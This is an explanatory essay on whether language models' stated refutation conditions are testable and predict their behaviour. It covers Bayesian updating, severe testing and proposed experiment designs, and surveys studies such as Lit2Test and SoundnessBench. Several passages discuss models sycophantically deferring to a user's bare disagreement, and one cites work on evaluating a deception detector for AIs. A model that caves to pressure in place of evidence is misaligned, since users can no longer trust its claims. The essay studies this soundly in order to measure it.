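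*ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a reply published in Times Higher Education, says that the charge misunderstands both the philosophy and the technology, and that Frankfurt's project was a moral one. Each half of the Glasgow argument also has problems. The first half implies that a weather station that prints its readings in full sentences is indifferent to truth, since it has no intentions either. We trust the station anyway because its readings depend on the weather. The second half depends on what developers reward. Raters who compare a model's answers can be fooled, but they mark down the errors they notice, so the training is not wholly indifferent to accuracy.

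Even if models do produce bullshit, their claims can still be refuted. Frankfurt said that bullshit need not be false, and it need not be irrefutable either. If a student bluffs in a seminar that the French Revolution began in 1798, the teacher can refute the claim with any textbook, but shouldn't put much weight on the student's assurance that a good source would change their mind. Similarly, if a model is indifferent to truth, the same evidence would still refute its claim, but its statements about its own future behavior would be very weak evidence of what it will do.

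### What models do with assertion and belief

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since a person may not know that it is raining, but nobody can sensibly assert it. G. E. Moore noticed this problem, now called Moore's paradox. The usual explanation is that asserting something implies that one believes it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used the paradox to test whether language models take this implication into account.

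The researchers gave 12 models sentences built from 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed." Each statement came with a harmless ending ("but that's okay"), a contradictory one ("but it isn't") or a Moorean one ("but I don't believe that"). The models had to judge whether the sentence made sense when someone called Robin sincerely said it. Overall, the models accepted the harmless version most often, then the Moorean version, then the contradiction. People rank the three versions in the same order. Rewording the Moorean sentence did not generally make the models more likely to accept it.

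When Robin read the statement from a worksheet and then added "but I don't believe that", acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average in models that reasoned before answering, and by 40 points in models that did not. The same classroom setting raised acceptance of the harmless sentence by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. So the models were responding to the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it aloud.

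The models did not seem to reach their answers by thinking about Robin. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what Robin would say in various situations, and separately which situations Robin might be in after saying the Moorean sentence. In one situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but feels sure that it isn't. Most models predicted that Robin would say the skywalk was unsafe, and ruled out the Moorean sentence. But when given the Moorean sentence, many of the same models answered that Robin was likely to be in this situation. Reasoning made such mismatches more common.

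The models' written reasoning suggests why. When the sentence came with no context, the models rejected it by citing a rule in 70 percent of the reasoning texts, often naming Moore. None of the 1,741 texts contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and belief to what Robin could assert. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so Zheng and colleagues treat this as further behavior rather than proof of a mechanism. They conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. A model could likewise learn that people who name a refutation condition ought to respect it, without applying that rule to its own claims. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because every question was about Robin.

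Some philosophers think that models plainly have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that models know things, such as the capital of France, and that whatever knows something also believes it. This argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that models have beliefs, because they will also doubt that models know things in the ordinary sense.

Bayesian epistemology avoids the question by treating belief as a degree of confidence. Confidence in a hypothesis should rise when evidence confirms it, fall when evidence disconfirms it, and stay the same when evidence is irrelevant. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether confidence follows this pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both now well out of date. They measured confidence from the models' own statements, from token probabilities and from repeated sampling.

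Good evidence raised confidence under all three methods, but other evidence had less consistent effects. On a set of science questions, GPT-3.5-turbo's average stated confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.71 when it received a passage about a different question, which should have made no difference. On arithmetic problems, misleading evidence raised its confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 percent. GPT-4o became significantly less confident when the evidence conflicted with the right answer. These averages are hard to interpret because a change in accuracy means that some answers changed too, so the averages before and after do not measure confidence in the same hypothesis.

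A prompt can also change what a model counts as believing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behavior. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop that identity without convincing evidence. Telling it "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. When they gave Gemini various fictional roles, it nearly always named its real identity once they told it to stop roleplaying. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself. Gemini may partly have been following a firmly worded instruction, but they think this explanation is less likely.

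A model prompted to act as a consultant for the agency that designed the page might blame the season. That would contradict what it wrote for the owner, but it need not be lying in either chat. If an experimenter takes a claim from one chat and presents the contrary evidence in another, they cannot tell whether the evidence or the new setting changed the answer.

### Ten answers to one question

Even the same prompt may produce different claims, because software picks each token from a range of probable ones. Suppose the owner asks the model the original question about the six countries in ten new chats. Six answers give the redesign as the cause, three give a price rise, and one is that the figures aren't enough to tell. Of the first six, four give the comparison with the other four countries as the test that could refute the claim, and two state that the claim would be wrong if the number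 of customers giving up at the checkout had not risen.

A rare answer is as refutable as the most common one, so the most common answer should not be treated as the model's real view and the others as noise. The owner who gets one of the price-rise answers still has a definite claim to test. Pooling the answers is worse than ignoring the rare ones, because each condition belongs to a particular claim. An equal fall in the other four countries counts against the redesign as the cause but not against a price rise in all ten. For checking facts, each claim should therefore keep the condition that came with it.

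The pattern of answers across many chats is a property of the model, rather than of a single chat. A probability attached to one answer won't reveal that pattern when the model reasons first, because, as Zheng and colleagues note, it reflects only the line of reasoning the model happened to sample. The experimenter has to ask repeatedly, and ten times is not many. If a model blames the redesign 60 percent of the time and nothing about it changes, the number of answers blaming the redesign will still differ by two or more between two batches of ten about half the time. A drop from six to four after the owner adds new figures is therefore weak evidence of a change. A difference of five or more would arise by chance only about 4 percent of the time.

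The owner can hold the claim fixed by keeping one chat, with the claim and its condition already in the context, and generating many continuations from that point. Some would follow the contrary figures and others a doubt expressed without evidence. The second group matters because models sometimes abandon even basic claims in dialogue. If the model withdraws the claim in nine out of ten continuations after the figures and in one out of ten after the doubt, it has a stable tendency to withdraw it in response to the figures, even though no single reply is certain.

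The predictive test requires only that kind of stability. The other two tests, whether a condition is testable and whether it bears on the claim, do not require even that, because a reader can judge both from the text. None of the three tests requires that the model already believe the claim. On Smith and colleagues' definition, the predictive test may even help to show whether it does. If treating the model as holding the redesign claim helps the owner forecast what it will do when the figures arrive, then to that extent the model believes the claim.

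## How to measure whether a stated condition is informative

We can calculate how strongly an observation bears on a claim once we have assigned probabilities to it, but we need an experiment to test whether a stated condition predicts what the model will do. No published study seems to have run the whole experiment on refutation conditions, though researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

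### What the observation does to the claim

Write H for the claim that the redesign accounts for more than half of the fall in the six countries, and E for the observation that paid orders in the other four fell by 6 percent or more. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the effect of seeing E:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. Suppose the owner again starts out 80 percent confident in H and gives E a 5 percent chance if H is true, to allow for something like a courier strike, but now gives E a 50 percent chance if H is false. The likelihood ratio is 1/10, so the odds of H fall from 4 to 0.4, and its probability falls from 80 to about 29 percent.

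If orders in the four countries hold up instead, the ratio is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and the probability rises to about 88 percent. This result is much more likely (86 percent versus 14 percent), but it changes the owner's probability much less. When the two results are weighted by their likelihood, the owner's probability still averages 80 percent, so nobody can know in advance that a fair test will make them more confident.

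The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the weight of evidence, which Igoe and colleagues report in decibans:

weight = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

Seeing E has a weight of −10 decibans, and not seeing it has a weight of about +2.8. The weights of independent observations add, so E and a second observation of equal weight would total −20 decibans and cut the claim's odds by a factor of 100.

"I would be wrong if" is a strong phrase for an observation that leaves H at 29 percent, and it may be far too strong if the model starts out more confident. If the model starts at 99 percent, the same evidence leaves H at 91 percent. A likelihood ratio of 1/10 lowers a claim below 50 percent only if it started below about 91 percent. A model that said it was 99 percent sure and keeps its claim after seeing E may be updating correctly, but it was wrong to call E a refutation.

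### How much a test is likely to tell

The likelihood ratio does not measure how likely E is to be observed. Suppose the model had written, "I would be wrong if someone confessed to sabotaging the payment system in the six countries," and that a confession has a probability of 0.0001 if H is true and 0.001 if H is false. The ratio is again 1/10, and a confession would again lower the owner's probability of H to 29 percent. But a confession should occur in only about one in 3,600 such cases, and its absence raises the probability of H only from 80 to 80.01 percent.

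Expected information captures the difference. Measure the owner's uncertainty by its entropy in bits, U(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 at 50 percent and 0 at certainty. The expected information of a test is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after it:

expected information = U(P(H)) − [P(E) × U(P(H | E)) + P(not E) × U(P(H | not E))]

For the four-country comparison, the expected reduction in uncertainty is 0.72 − (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.86 × 0.52), or about 0.155 bits. If E occurs, the owner ends up less certain than before, because 29 percent is closer to 50 percent than 80 percent is. The test is still worth making because it reduces uncertainty on average.

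| The model would be wrong if ... | P(E if H) | P(E if not H) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of E | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| orders fell by 6 percent or more in the other four countries | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1/10 | 14% | 0.155 bits |
| someone confessed to sabotage | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1/10 | 0.03% | 0.00025 bits |
| something other than the redesign caused most of the fall | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 0.72 bits |

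The confession is about 600 times less informative than the comparison. Like the server logs in Laudan's objection, it has almost no chance of refuting the claim.

The condition in the bottom row gets the highest possible score but is useless because it just restates "not H". The owner would have to settle whether H is true before finding out whether the condition is met. The calculation therefore only makes sense for observations that somebody can make without first deciding whether H is true. The condition "I would be wrong if a more careful analysis found no effect" is nearly as bad, unless the model names the analysis.

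Igoe and colleagues used expected information to choose experiments. They gave models a biological hypothesis and descriptions of 16 experiments, and each model chose which result to see. When models were asked directly, the best first choices yielded 0.062 bits on average, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. A procedure that calculated expected information from a specially trained model's probabilities yielded 0.155 bits, but a version of that model did no better than the others when asked directly. Good probabilities were therefore not enough to produce a good choice without the calculation. A model that states a refutation condition in one sentence may likewise miss a better one that could be found by calculating expected information from its own probabilities.

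### What a claim earns by passing

If orders in the four countries hold up, the redesign claim has passed its test, but a false claim can also pass an easy test. For data to support a hypothesis, *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2026) requires that the data agree with it and that the hypothesis would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. In the checkout case, the probability in the second requirement is P(E | not H), which is only 50 percent. The four-country comparison would miss half of all false claims of this kind, so passing it is a modest achievement, even though it raises the owner's confidence in the claim to 88 percent. Passing means even less when the test is whether anyone confesses to sabotage, because that test has only a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a false claim.

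Mayo also objects that people often calculate likelihood ratios against a convenient rival. In one example, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so gives "90 percent of swans are white" an infinite likelihood ratio over it, but barely helps rule out 30 percent or 60 percent. The same can happen in the shop example. Suppose "not H" consists of two equally likely rivals, a price rise in all ten countries and a competitor that opened in the six. E has a 95 percent chance under the price rise and 5 percent under the competitor, which averages to the 50 percent used so far. If orders in the four hold up, the probability of the price rise drops from 10 percent to under 1 percent, while that of the competitor goes from 10 to 11 percent. A model that compares the redesign only with a price rise will report a ratio of 19 to 1 in the redesign's favor, even though the test cannot distinguish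 the redesign from the competitor.

Mayo directs this criticism at tests that compare two chosen hypotheses, and grants that Bayesian reasoning in general need not have the problem. A Bayesian can average over the rivals, as above, but someone has to think of each rival and give it a probability. If a model gives only one condition, it helps to ask which other explanations would also have passed the test.

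The likelihood ratio also does not depend on how the test was chosen. Suppose a model has ten facts in front of it, picks one that favors its claim, and says that the opposite would have refuted it. Many Bayesians hold that picking the fact this way does not change its value as evidence. Mayo objects that such a procedure would nearly always produce a pass, whether or not the claim was true. For an owner deciding how far to trust a chatbot's habit of testing itself, Mayo's objection seems right, because the owner is relying on the procedure. Asking for the condition before supplying the figures helps only if everyone then keeps to it. Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration, which means publishing a test plan in advance, does not make severity in Mayo's sense easier to assess if researchers may deviate from the plan, because deviations raise the error rate by an unknown amount. A model that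 names a threshold of 6 percent and later dismisses a figure of 9 percent as "not really comparable" has deviated in this way.

### The same claim in four kinds of chat

None of this shows what the model will do. To find out, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Give the model the six countries' figures, ask what caused the fall, and record its claim and probability.
2. Ask what would show the claim to be wrong, and record the condition.
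3. Open many new chats that contain the figures, the question and the claim, but not the condition.
4. Add one of four texts to each chat: the evidence the model named, equally strong contrary evidence it did not name, an irrelevant remark, or bare disagreement.
5. Ask again for the main cause and a probability, and count a retraction if the model no longer blames the redesign.

The figures in this table are invented, and show how two models might behave.

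| Text added to the chat | Example | Model A retracts | Model B retracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named evidence | Paid orders in the other four countries fell by 9 percent | 70% | 70% |
| Unnamed evidence | Sales in the six began falling two weeks before the new page went live | 65% | 20% |
| Irrelevant text | The warehouse replaced its shelving in May | 5% | 5% |
| Bare disagreement | "I don't think it was the page." | 30% | 5% |

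Model A's stated condition adds almost nothing to what an observer could have guessed, although the top row alone suggests that both models usually retract when they said they would. An observer who knows only that the new evidence is strong and contrary would give Model A a 67.5 percent chance of retracting in either of the first two kinds of chat. Reading the condition changes the forecast to 70 percent for one and 65 percent for the other, which lowers the average squared error from 0.2194 to 0.2188. For Model B, reading the condition lowers the error from 0.2475 to 0.185.

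Even the five-point difference for Model A might be due to chance, because its standard error with 100 chats of each kind is 6.6 points. An experimenter would need about 1,400 chats of each kind to detect a difference of that size reliably. They would also need to repeat the test on many claims, since one shop's sales may be unusual.

Model B reasons worse than Model A. If the unnamed evidence is as strong as the named evidence, a model should respond to both about equally, as Model A does. Model A's condition is redundant because the model responds to strong evidence in general and the owner can judge which evidence is strong, though the condition may still help identify figures worth checking. To test whether Model A has information about itself that a reader lacks, the experimenter has to find cases where its forecast and the reader's would differ. One way is to ask Model A for a contrary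 finding that would *not* make it withdraw its claim. If it names an earlier start to the fall, but then withdraws the claim 65 percent of the time when shown that finding, it has forecast its own behavior badly.

To match the strength of the evidence in each pair, people who have not seen the model's condition should estimate the likelihood ratio of each piece, and the experimenter should use pairs whose two estimates agree. If the experimenter instead chose pairs that move the model equally, the test would be guaranteed to find no difference.

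### Separating evidence from pressure and wording

Model A retracts 30 percent of the time when someone merely disagrees. A user who pastes in contrary figures usually seems to disagree too, so some of the 70 percent may be deference. The test should present the figures neutrally, without "so you were wrong".

A model that moves toward a user's opinion isn't always being sycophantic, since the owner knows the shop and "I don't think it was the page" may reflect information the model lacks. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) address this by asking for the same probability with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed person's opinion, and with the user's own ("I"). A shift toward the unnamed person's opinion could be a response to evidence, but any further shift when the opinion is the user's is harder to justify that way. An experimenter could split the disagreement chats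 similarly, so that half report that "someone" doubts the page was to blame. This control is imperfect, since the owner may know more than an unnamed someone.

Atwell and colleagues also check whether a model's updates are consistent with its own numbers. They ask for the prior, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and its probability if the claim is false, then calculate the posterior and compare it with the one the model states. If a model gives 80, 5 and 50 percent and then reports 60 percent after seeing the evidence, it has moved too little, because its own answers imply 29 percent. (The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is a related measure that uses token probabilities.) A model can pass this check and still be wrong, because all three of its numbers may be inaccurate. Igoe and colleagues instead compare updates with the truth. If a model's updates are the right size,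 the odds that a hypothesis turns out to be true should be ten times as high after an update of 10 decibans as after no update. On average, every model's updates were too large, although the excess could have been chance for one model that they had trained on the task. A model that sharply lowers its probability after seeing the evidence it named may therefore be overreacting, even though it has done what it said it would.

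Small changes in how evidence is introduced can also affect how models respond to it. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models everyday scenes with a hypothesis about each, then added one sentence that human annotators had marked as strengthening or weakening the hypothesis. Some prompts introduced the sentence with "Here is something else you learned" and others with "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model setups, the second wording reduced movement in the right direction by 2 to 9 percentage points. Named and unnamed evidence should therefore have the same introduction, because otherwise a difference in how models respond to them may come from the wording.

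Two other features of Jhang's design are worth copying. One is to ask for the first and second probabilities in separate calls, so that the model does not see its earlier number. The other is to pair each weakening sentence with a strengthening one. Half the difference between the two resulting probabilities is then the average movement in the right direction, whatever the starting point:

½ × [(p after strengthening − p before) + (p before − p after weakening)] = ½ × (p after strengthening − p after weakening)

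Models also tend to answer 0 or 100 percent. Such an estimate can move in only one direction, and its log-odds are infinite. Jhang found fewer of these answers when models gave five weighted estimates instead of one, but in most setups the average of the five moved less in response to the evidence than the single estimate did.

### Whose condition, and who can see it

If Model A retracts its claim more often on the evidence it named, it may be able to predict what would change its own answer, or it may just have named what usually counts as good evidence about sales. To separate these explanations, the experimenter gives a different model the same figures and claim, has it write a condition, and tests Model A on that condition too. If the other model's conditions predict Model A's retractions just as well, the test shows no sign that Model A has privileged access to what would change its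 answer. Studies of counterfactual simulatability, which measure how well an explanation lets an observer predict a model's answers on changed inputs, need a similar comparison. The owner may not care about the result, since a condition that works is useful whichever model wrote it.

As a further control, the new chats described above leave out the stated condition. If the condition stayed in the chat, the model might withdraw its claim because it had earlier said it would. But the claim would also be in the chat, and staying consistent with it would be a reason for the model to keep it.

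Only the pull toward the claim has been measured well so far. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models a two-choice question about a city's latitude, then passed on advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. In some cases the first answer stayed visible, and in others "xx" replaced it. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model from 2025, changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5 percent when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted the answer, the figures were 39.2 and 85.0 percent. When the answer was visible and there was no advice, the model never changed it.

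In an easier task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers planted a wrong answer as if the model had given it. The model changed that answer 74.5 percent of the time but changed its own answers, which were right, only 8.8 percent of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. It was also too sensitive to contradiction. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice moved it by about the right amount. This kind of oversensitivity could produce a high retraction rate on the named evidence, which is another reason to test contrary evidence that the model did not name.

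An experimenter would want to test all four combinations of showing or hiding the claim and showing or hiding the condition. (When the claim is hidden, a "retraction" means that the new answer differs from the old one.) Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model retracts 70 percent of the time when its condition is shown and 40 percent when it is hidden. Much of the effect then comes from the sentence itself, which works like an instruction. To test this directly, the experimenter could insert a silly condition as if the model had written it, such as "I would be wrong if the warehouse replaced its shelving". If the model gives up the redesign claim because of it, the model is following the text and not weighing evidence.

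If a model treats the condition it wrote as an instruction, the owner learns nothing from that condition about other chats in which the model makes the same claim without writing it. An owner who stays in one chat might still be content, provided the condition is a good one. People also make public commitments partly to bind themselves.

### When a model should do what it said

Bayesian philosophers have a norm that explains why it would be wrong to ignore a condition once it is met. According to *Conditionalization*, a survey of the subject, the thought behind it is that "our learning should reflect our past suppositions". If p is a person's probability before learning E, q is their probability afterwards, and E is everything they learn, then:

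q(H) = p(H | E)

If a model gives a claim H a 29 percent probability supposing that E is true, it should give H the same probability after learning E and nothing else. Economists use the same benchmark for people. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) describes it as an equivalence between the beliefs people hold after receiving new information and the beliefs they form in advance for the case where they receive it.

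People don't always meet this standard. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked students about the 1992 US presidential election. Some saw on a website whether Bill Clinton had won one state, then gave the probability of the same result in a second state. Others were asked about the same pairs of states but only supposed the first result, and a control group heard nothing about a first state. The average probability was 0.64 for students who learned the result, 0.53 for those who supposed it and 0.51 for the control group, so supposing had almost no effect. A model asked for a refutation condition also has to suppose something, so if it names the wrong one, it may be failing at something people find hard too. The experiment is easy to adapt to models, with one set of chats in which the model learns E, another in which it supposes E, and a third that never mentions E.

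The best-known argument for conditionalization is about bets. Suppose the owner now puts 29 percent on H given E, but would still put 80 percent on H after seeing E. A bookmaker who knows this can offer the following:

- The owner sells, for $29, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. The deal is off if E does not occur.
- The owner pays $2.80 for a ticket that pays $20 if E occurs, which is fair at a 14 percent chance.
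- If E occurs, the owner buys back the first ticket for $80.

Each deal looks fair to the owner at the time. If E does not occur, the owner loses $2.80. If E occurs, the owner loses $51 on the first ticket and gains $17.20 on the other, a net loss of about $34 whether or not the redesign was to blame.

Critics reply that it isn't obviously irrational to accept bets at different times that add up to a loss, because the bettor judges them by different probabilities. Even if the argument works, its conclusion is limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes that the main arguments support a norm about plans, not one about acts: anyone who has a plan for learning E should plan to conditionalize. Whether they must carry out that plan once they learn E is a separate question. A stated refutation condition is a plan of this kind, and there are several good reasons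 to depart from one.

The most common case is that the model learns something besides E. For example, the owner may report the 9 percent fall in the four countries and add that a software error had shown the new page to most shoppers there. The redesign claim then predicts a similar fall, so the model should keep the claim. Doing so breaks the model's simple promise but not the norm, which applies to everything the model has learned.

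The evidence may also be uncertain. Richard Jeffrey's generalization of the rule covers this by averaging:

q(H) = p(H | E) × q(E) + p(H | not E) × q(not E)

If there is a 70 percent chance that the four-country figures are right, the probability of H should be 0.7 × 0.29 + 0.3 × 0.88, or about 47 percent. A model can therefore reasonably give less weight to figures the owner only half remembers.

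In other cases it is reasonable to change one's mind without new evidence. Einstein rightly became more confident in general relativity when he found in 1915 that it accounted for Mercury's orbit, although the data were decades old. Similarly, a model might notice when rereading the original figures that sales in two of the six countries were already falling before the launch. If it then withdraws its claim after the remark about shelving, the experimenter would count the retraction as groundless. The experimenter may find the model's reason by reading its reply. The test can also be affected if a product drops the oldest messages from a long chat, because the model may no longer have the figures on which it based its claim or its condition.

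Someone may also mention an explanation that nobody had considered, such as a new security rule that made banks in the six countries reject more cards. One Bayesian proposal is to lower the probabilities of the old explanations to make room for the new one, while keeping the ratios among them the same. Suppose the redesign was four times as likely as all the other explanations combined, and the security rule seems as likely as those others combined. The ratios become 4 to 1 to 1, and the probability of the redesign falls from 80 to 67 percent. A model that lowers its confidence by this much is responding to the new explanation rather than giving in to the user. The bare disagreement in the experiment therefore must not introduce a new explanation, so the user could say "I don't think it was the page" but not "Couldn't the banks have been rejecting cards?"

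## Are the conditions that models write testable?

Whether a model respects its own refutation conditions matters only if someone can test those conditions. Software that generates research ideas may check only that a condition exists. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI scientist whose code sends a research plan back to the model if the plan's falsification criterion is empty, so the words "it depends" would pass that check.

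Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, studied the content of such conditions. Their benchmark, Lit2Test, requires every research proposal to include the result that would refute it, and uses another model to compare the proposals.

### Six fields and 1,200 pairs

The researchers sorted 800 machine learning papers into 200 groups of four. The papers in a group share a topic but leave a disagreement that a small experiment could settle. For each group, four models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2) read the papers' titles, abstracts and known limitations, and each model wrote one "minimal falsifiable next-step test". OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models.

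One group of papers is about answering questions on very long documents. One paper reports that a model invents fewer facts if it retrieves the relevant passages before reasoning over them. Another argues that retrieving more text is enough if the model can read long inputs. The judge preferred a proposal to give both methods the same amount of retrieved text and track how often their answers made unsupported claims as that amount grew. The losing proposal named no observation that would contradict it and exceeded the computing budget.

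The table shows the six fields filled in for a proposal like the winning one. The disagreement, the equal amounts of text and the metric come from the real case, and the other details are invented.

| Field | What it must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literature gap | A tension or missing comparison across the four papers | Nobody has compared the two methods on equal amounts of retrieved text |
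| Hypothesis | A directional claim with its conditions and mechanism | Picking out the relevant passages first reduces unsupported claims, because the model is less distracted by the rest |
| Minimal test | The smallest experiment that can decide the matter | Answer the same 300 questions with and without that step, using 4, 16 and 64 passages |
| Decisive metric | One measurement that bears on the mechanism | The share of claims that no retrieved passage supports |
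| Supporting result | The observation that would confirm the hypothesis | The share is lower with the step, and the gap widens as passages are added |
| Falsifying result | The observation that would reject it | With 64 passages, the share is no lower with the step than without it |

The last two fields need not cover every outcome. For example, if the step lowered the share by 3 percentage points however many passages the model read, neither result would occur. Wang and colleagues also accept a falsifying result without numbers, as long as the metric, the comparison and the contrary observation are clear.

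The four proposals in each group make six pairs, for a total of 1,200. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that wrote none of the proposals, judged each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. The ranking uses only the 950 pairs in which it chose the same winner both times. In the other 250, its choice changed with the order or it called at least one tie. GPT-5.2 came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A second judge from another company produced the same ranking.

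### What separated the proposals

For 90 of the pairs, the judge also compared the proposals on five qualities, again in both orders, which gave 180 judgments. It rated one proposal more falsifiable than the other in only 33 of these judgments, and falsifiability was the only deciding quality in one. The models differed mostly in how small and feasible their tests were and how well their metrics fitted their hypotheses.

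Wang and colleagues describe two proposals with nearly the same hypothesis. One used an overall score that would improve under many different mechanisms, and the other used a measurement that isolated the proposed mechanism. The judge preferred the second proposal whichever was shown first, and most of the human annotators preferred it too. They were right, because the overall score was of little use for distinguishing the hypothesis from its rivals. How much even a clear falsifying result counts against a hypothesis therefore depends on the test and the metric.

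The researchers also tested the judge on proposals they had damaged on purpose. When they put an obvious defect into the falsifying result in 20 cases, the judge preferred the intact version in all 40 comparisons. With subtler, more natural defects, it preferred the intact version only about 54 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for subtle defects in the metric. When the researchers reworded a field without harming it, the judge called a tie every time, so it was responding to content and not to style.

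In another check, the judge compared proposals that included a falsifying result with otherwise identical ones that lacked it, and showed no systematic preference. An obviously bad condition hurt a proposal, but leaving the condition out did not. One likely reason is that a reader who knows the metric and the supporting result can usually work out what would count against the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues conclude that the falsifying-result field is useful for auditing, because it gives a reader a commitment to check, but does not make the proposal better.

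Three computer science undergraduates scored the proposals for 20 of the groups. They gave winning proposals no higher falsifiability scores than losing ones. This is weak evidence, because the students often disagreed. Their agreement in choosing winners (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.238, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Why the conditions tied

Wang and colleagues read the ties as a sign that models reliably meet a minimum standard of falsifiability. The results from deliberately damaged conditions partly support this. An obvious defect lowered the falsifiability score by an average of 1.95 points on a scale from 0 to 4, so the intact conditions must have averaged at least 1.95 and cannot all have been worthless. But the ties don't show how good the conditions were, because two mediocre conditions can tie as easily as two excellent ones.

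The judge may also have missed real differences. If it overlooks many subtle defects that researchers plant, it probably overlooks some that models produce on their own, and then calls a tie. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this more plausible. It extracted 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could adequately test the hypothesis. On average, the models approved 74 percent of the 458 proposals that reviewers of the original papers had rated low on soundness. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judged Lit2Test, also approved 74 percent of them.

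The reviewers had seen the results, which may have lowered their ratings, so Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved an average of 65 percent of the plans that these researchers called unsound. A stricter prompt told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. Measured against the reviewers' ratings, this reduced wrong approvals to 20 percent, but the share of sound proposals that the models recognized also fell, from 92 percent to 36 percent, and GPT-5.4 rejected all the sound proposals.

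As in Lit2Test, crude defects were easy to spot. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 percent to 1 percent. A subtler defect appeared in a proposal to train a speech system on sound and video but run it on only one of them. The hypothesis was that this would be more accurate than training on one alone and more efficient to run than using both. The plan listed metrics for accuracy but none for efficiency, so no planned measurement could refute the efficiency claim. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission but approved the plan anyway, so the problem in such cases is how much weight a model gives to a flaw it has found.

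These results don't directly apply to Lit2Test, because choosing the better of two proposals may be easier than approving or rejecting one. But prompted judges can miss distinctions in comparisons too. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) found that models' prompted verdicts were worse for ranking scientific hypotheses than a score calculated from a model's own token probabilities.

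The simplest explanation for the ties is that the field is easy to fill. The prompt asked for a falsifying result, and software sent back any answer that lacked one. A model that has just written "unsupported claims will fall" can write "unsupported claims will not fall" without further reasoning about the experiment. This also explains why removing the field made no difference, which the minimum-standard reading does not explain by itself. The judge probably did not overlook the missing field, since it noticed every obviously damaged one. To test the explanation, researchers could replace each falsifying result with a mechanical negation of the supporting result. If the judge still called ties, the models' own wording would have added nothing.

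Most of the conditions in Lit2Test were therefore probably testable, at least in the sense that a reader could tell which result would meet them. But the models were prompted to write a falsifiable test about machine learning, so this doesn't show that a chatbot would include such a condition unprompted, or write an equally clear one about a fall in sales. Prompts in other systems are less demanding. In *Before the Action* (2026), a model generating social science hypotheses is prompted for a "falsifiable or assessable claim" and a plan for how the claim "could be validated", but not for what would count against it.

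A format can also make the field harder to fill. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) presents IdeaSpark, a system that must name the quantity a proposed mechanism depends on and a control experiment that could refute the mechanism. The predicted effect has to appear in the final outcome, because an instruction like "intervene on X so that X becomes zero" tests only a definition. In one example, the model proposes a training method meant to work by giving more credit to the decisive passages of a long text. The control gives the same amount of credit to random passages. If accuracy stays just as high, the gain did not come from finding the decisive passages. Mechanically negating the supporting result would not have produced this control.

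IdeaSpark also compares the text of the condition before and after later revisions, so that the model cannot soften it unnoticed. The condition gives a direction but no numerical threshold, which leaves some room to argue later about whether it was met. When other models compared IdeaSpark's ideas with those of rival systems, they saw only the title, motivation and method, so the high scores they gave IdeaSpark don't show whether its stricter conditions were any better.

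### Running the tests

Wang and colleagues did not run any of the proposed tests, and a test that reads well may be impossible to carry out. In *HARPA*, Vasu, Jansen and colleagues (2025) gave model-written proposals to CodeScientist, an agent that writes and runs experiments as computer programs. The agent successfully executed 20 of 40 proposals from their own system, which builds proposals from trends and gaps in the literature, and 11 of 40 from an earlier system. They ran each proposal five times, and the average share of successful runs was much lower, at 24 percent for their system and 6.5 percent for the earlier one.

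In this study, a "success" means the agent carried out the experiment faithfully, whether the result supported or rejected the hypothesis. That is the right measure for testability, because a test that refutes its hypothesis has still worked. In a larger set of 1,222 proposals, 29 percent succeeded, 52 percent failed and the rest were uncertain. The agent surely caused some of the failures, and today's agents are far better at programming, so the figures probably understate how many proposals could be tested.

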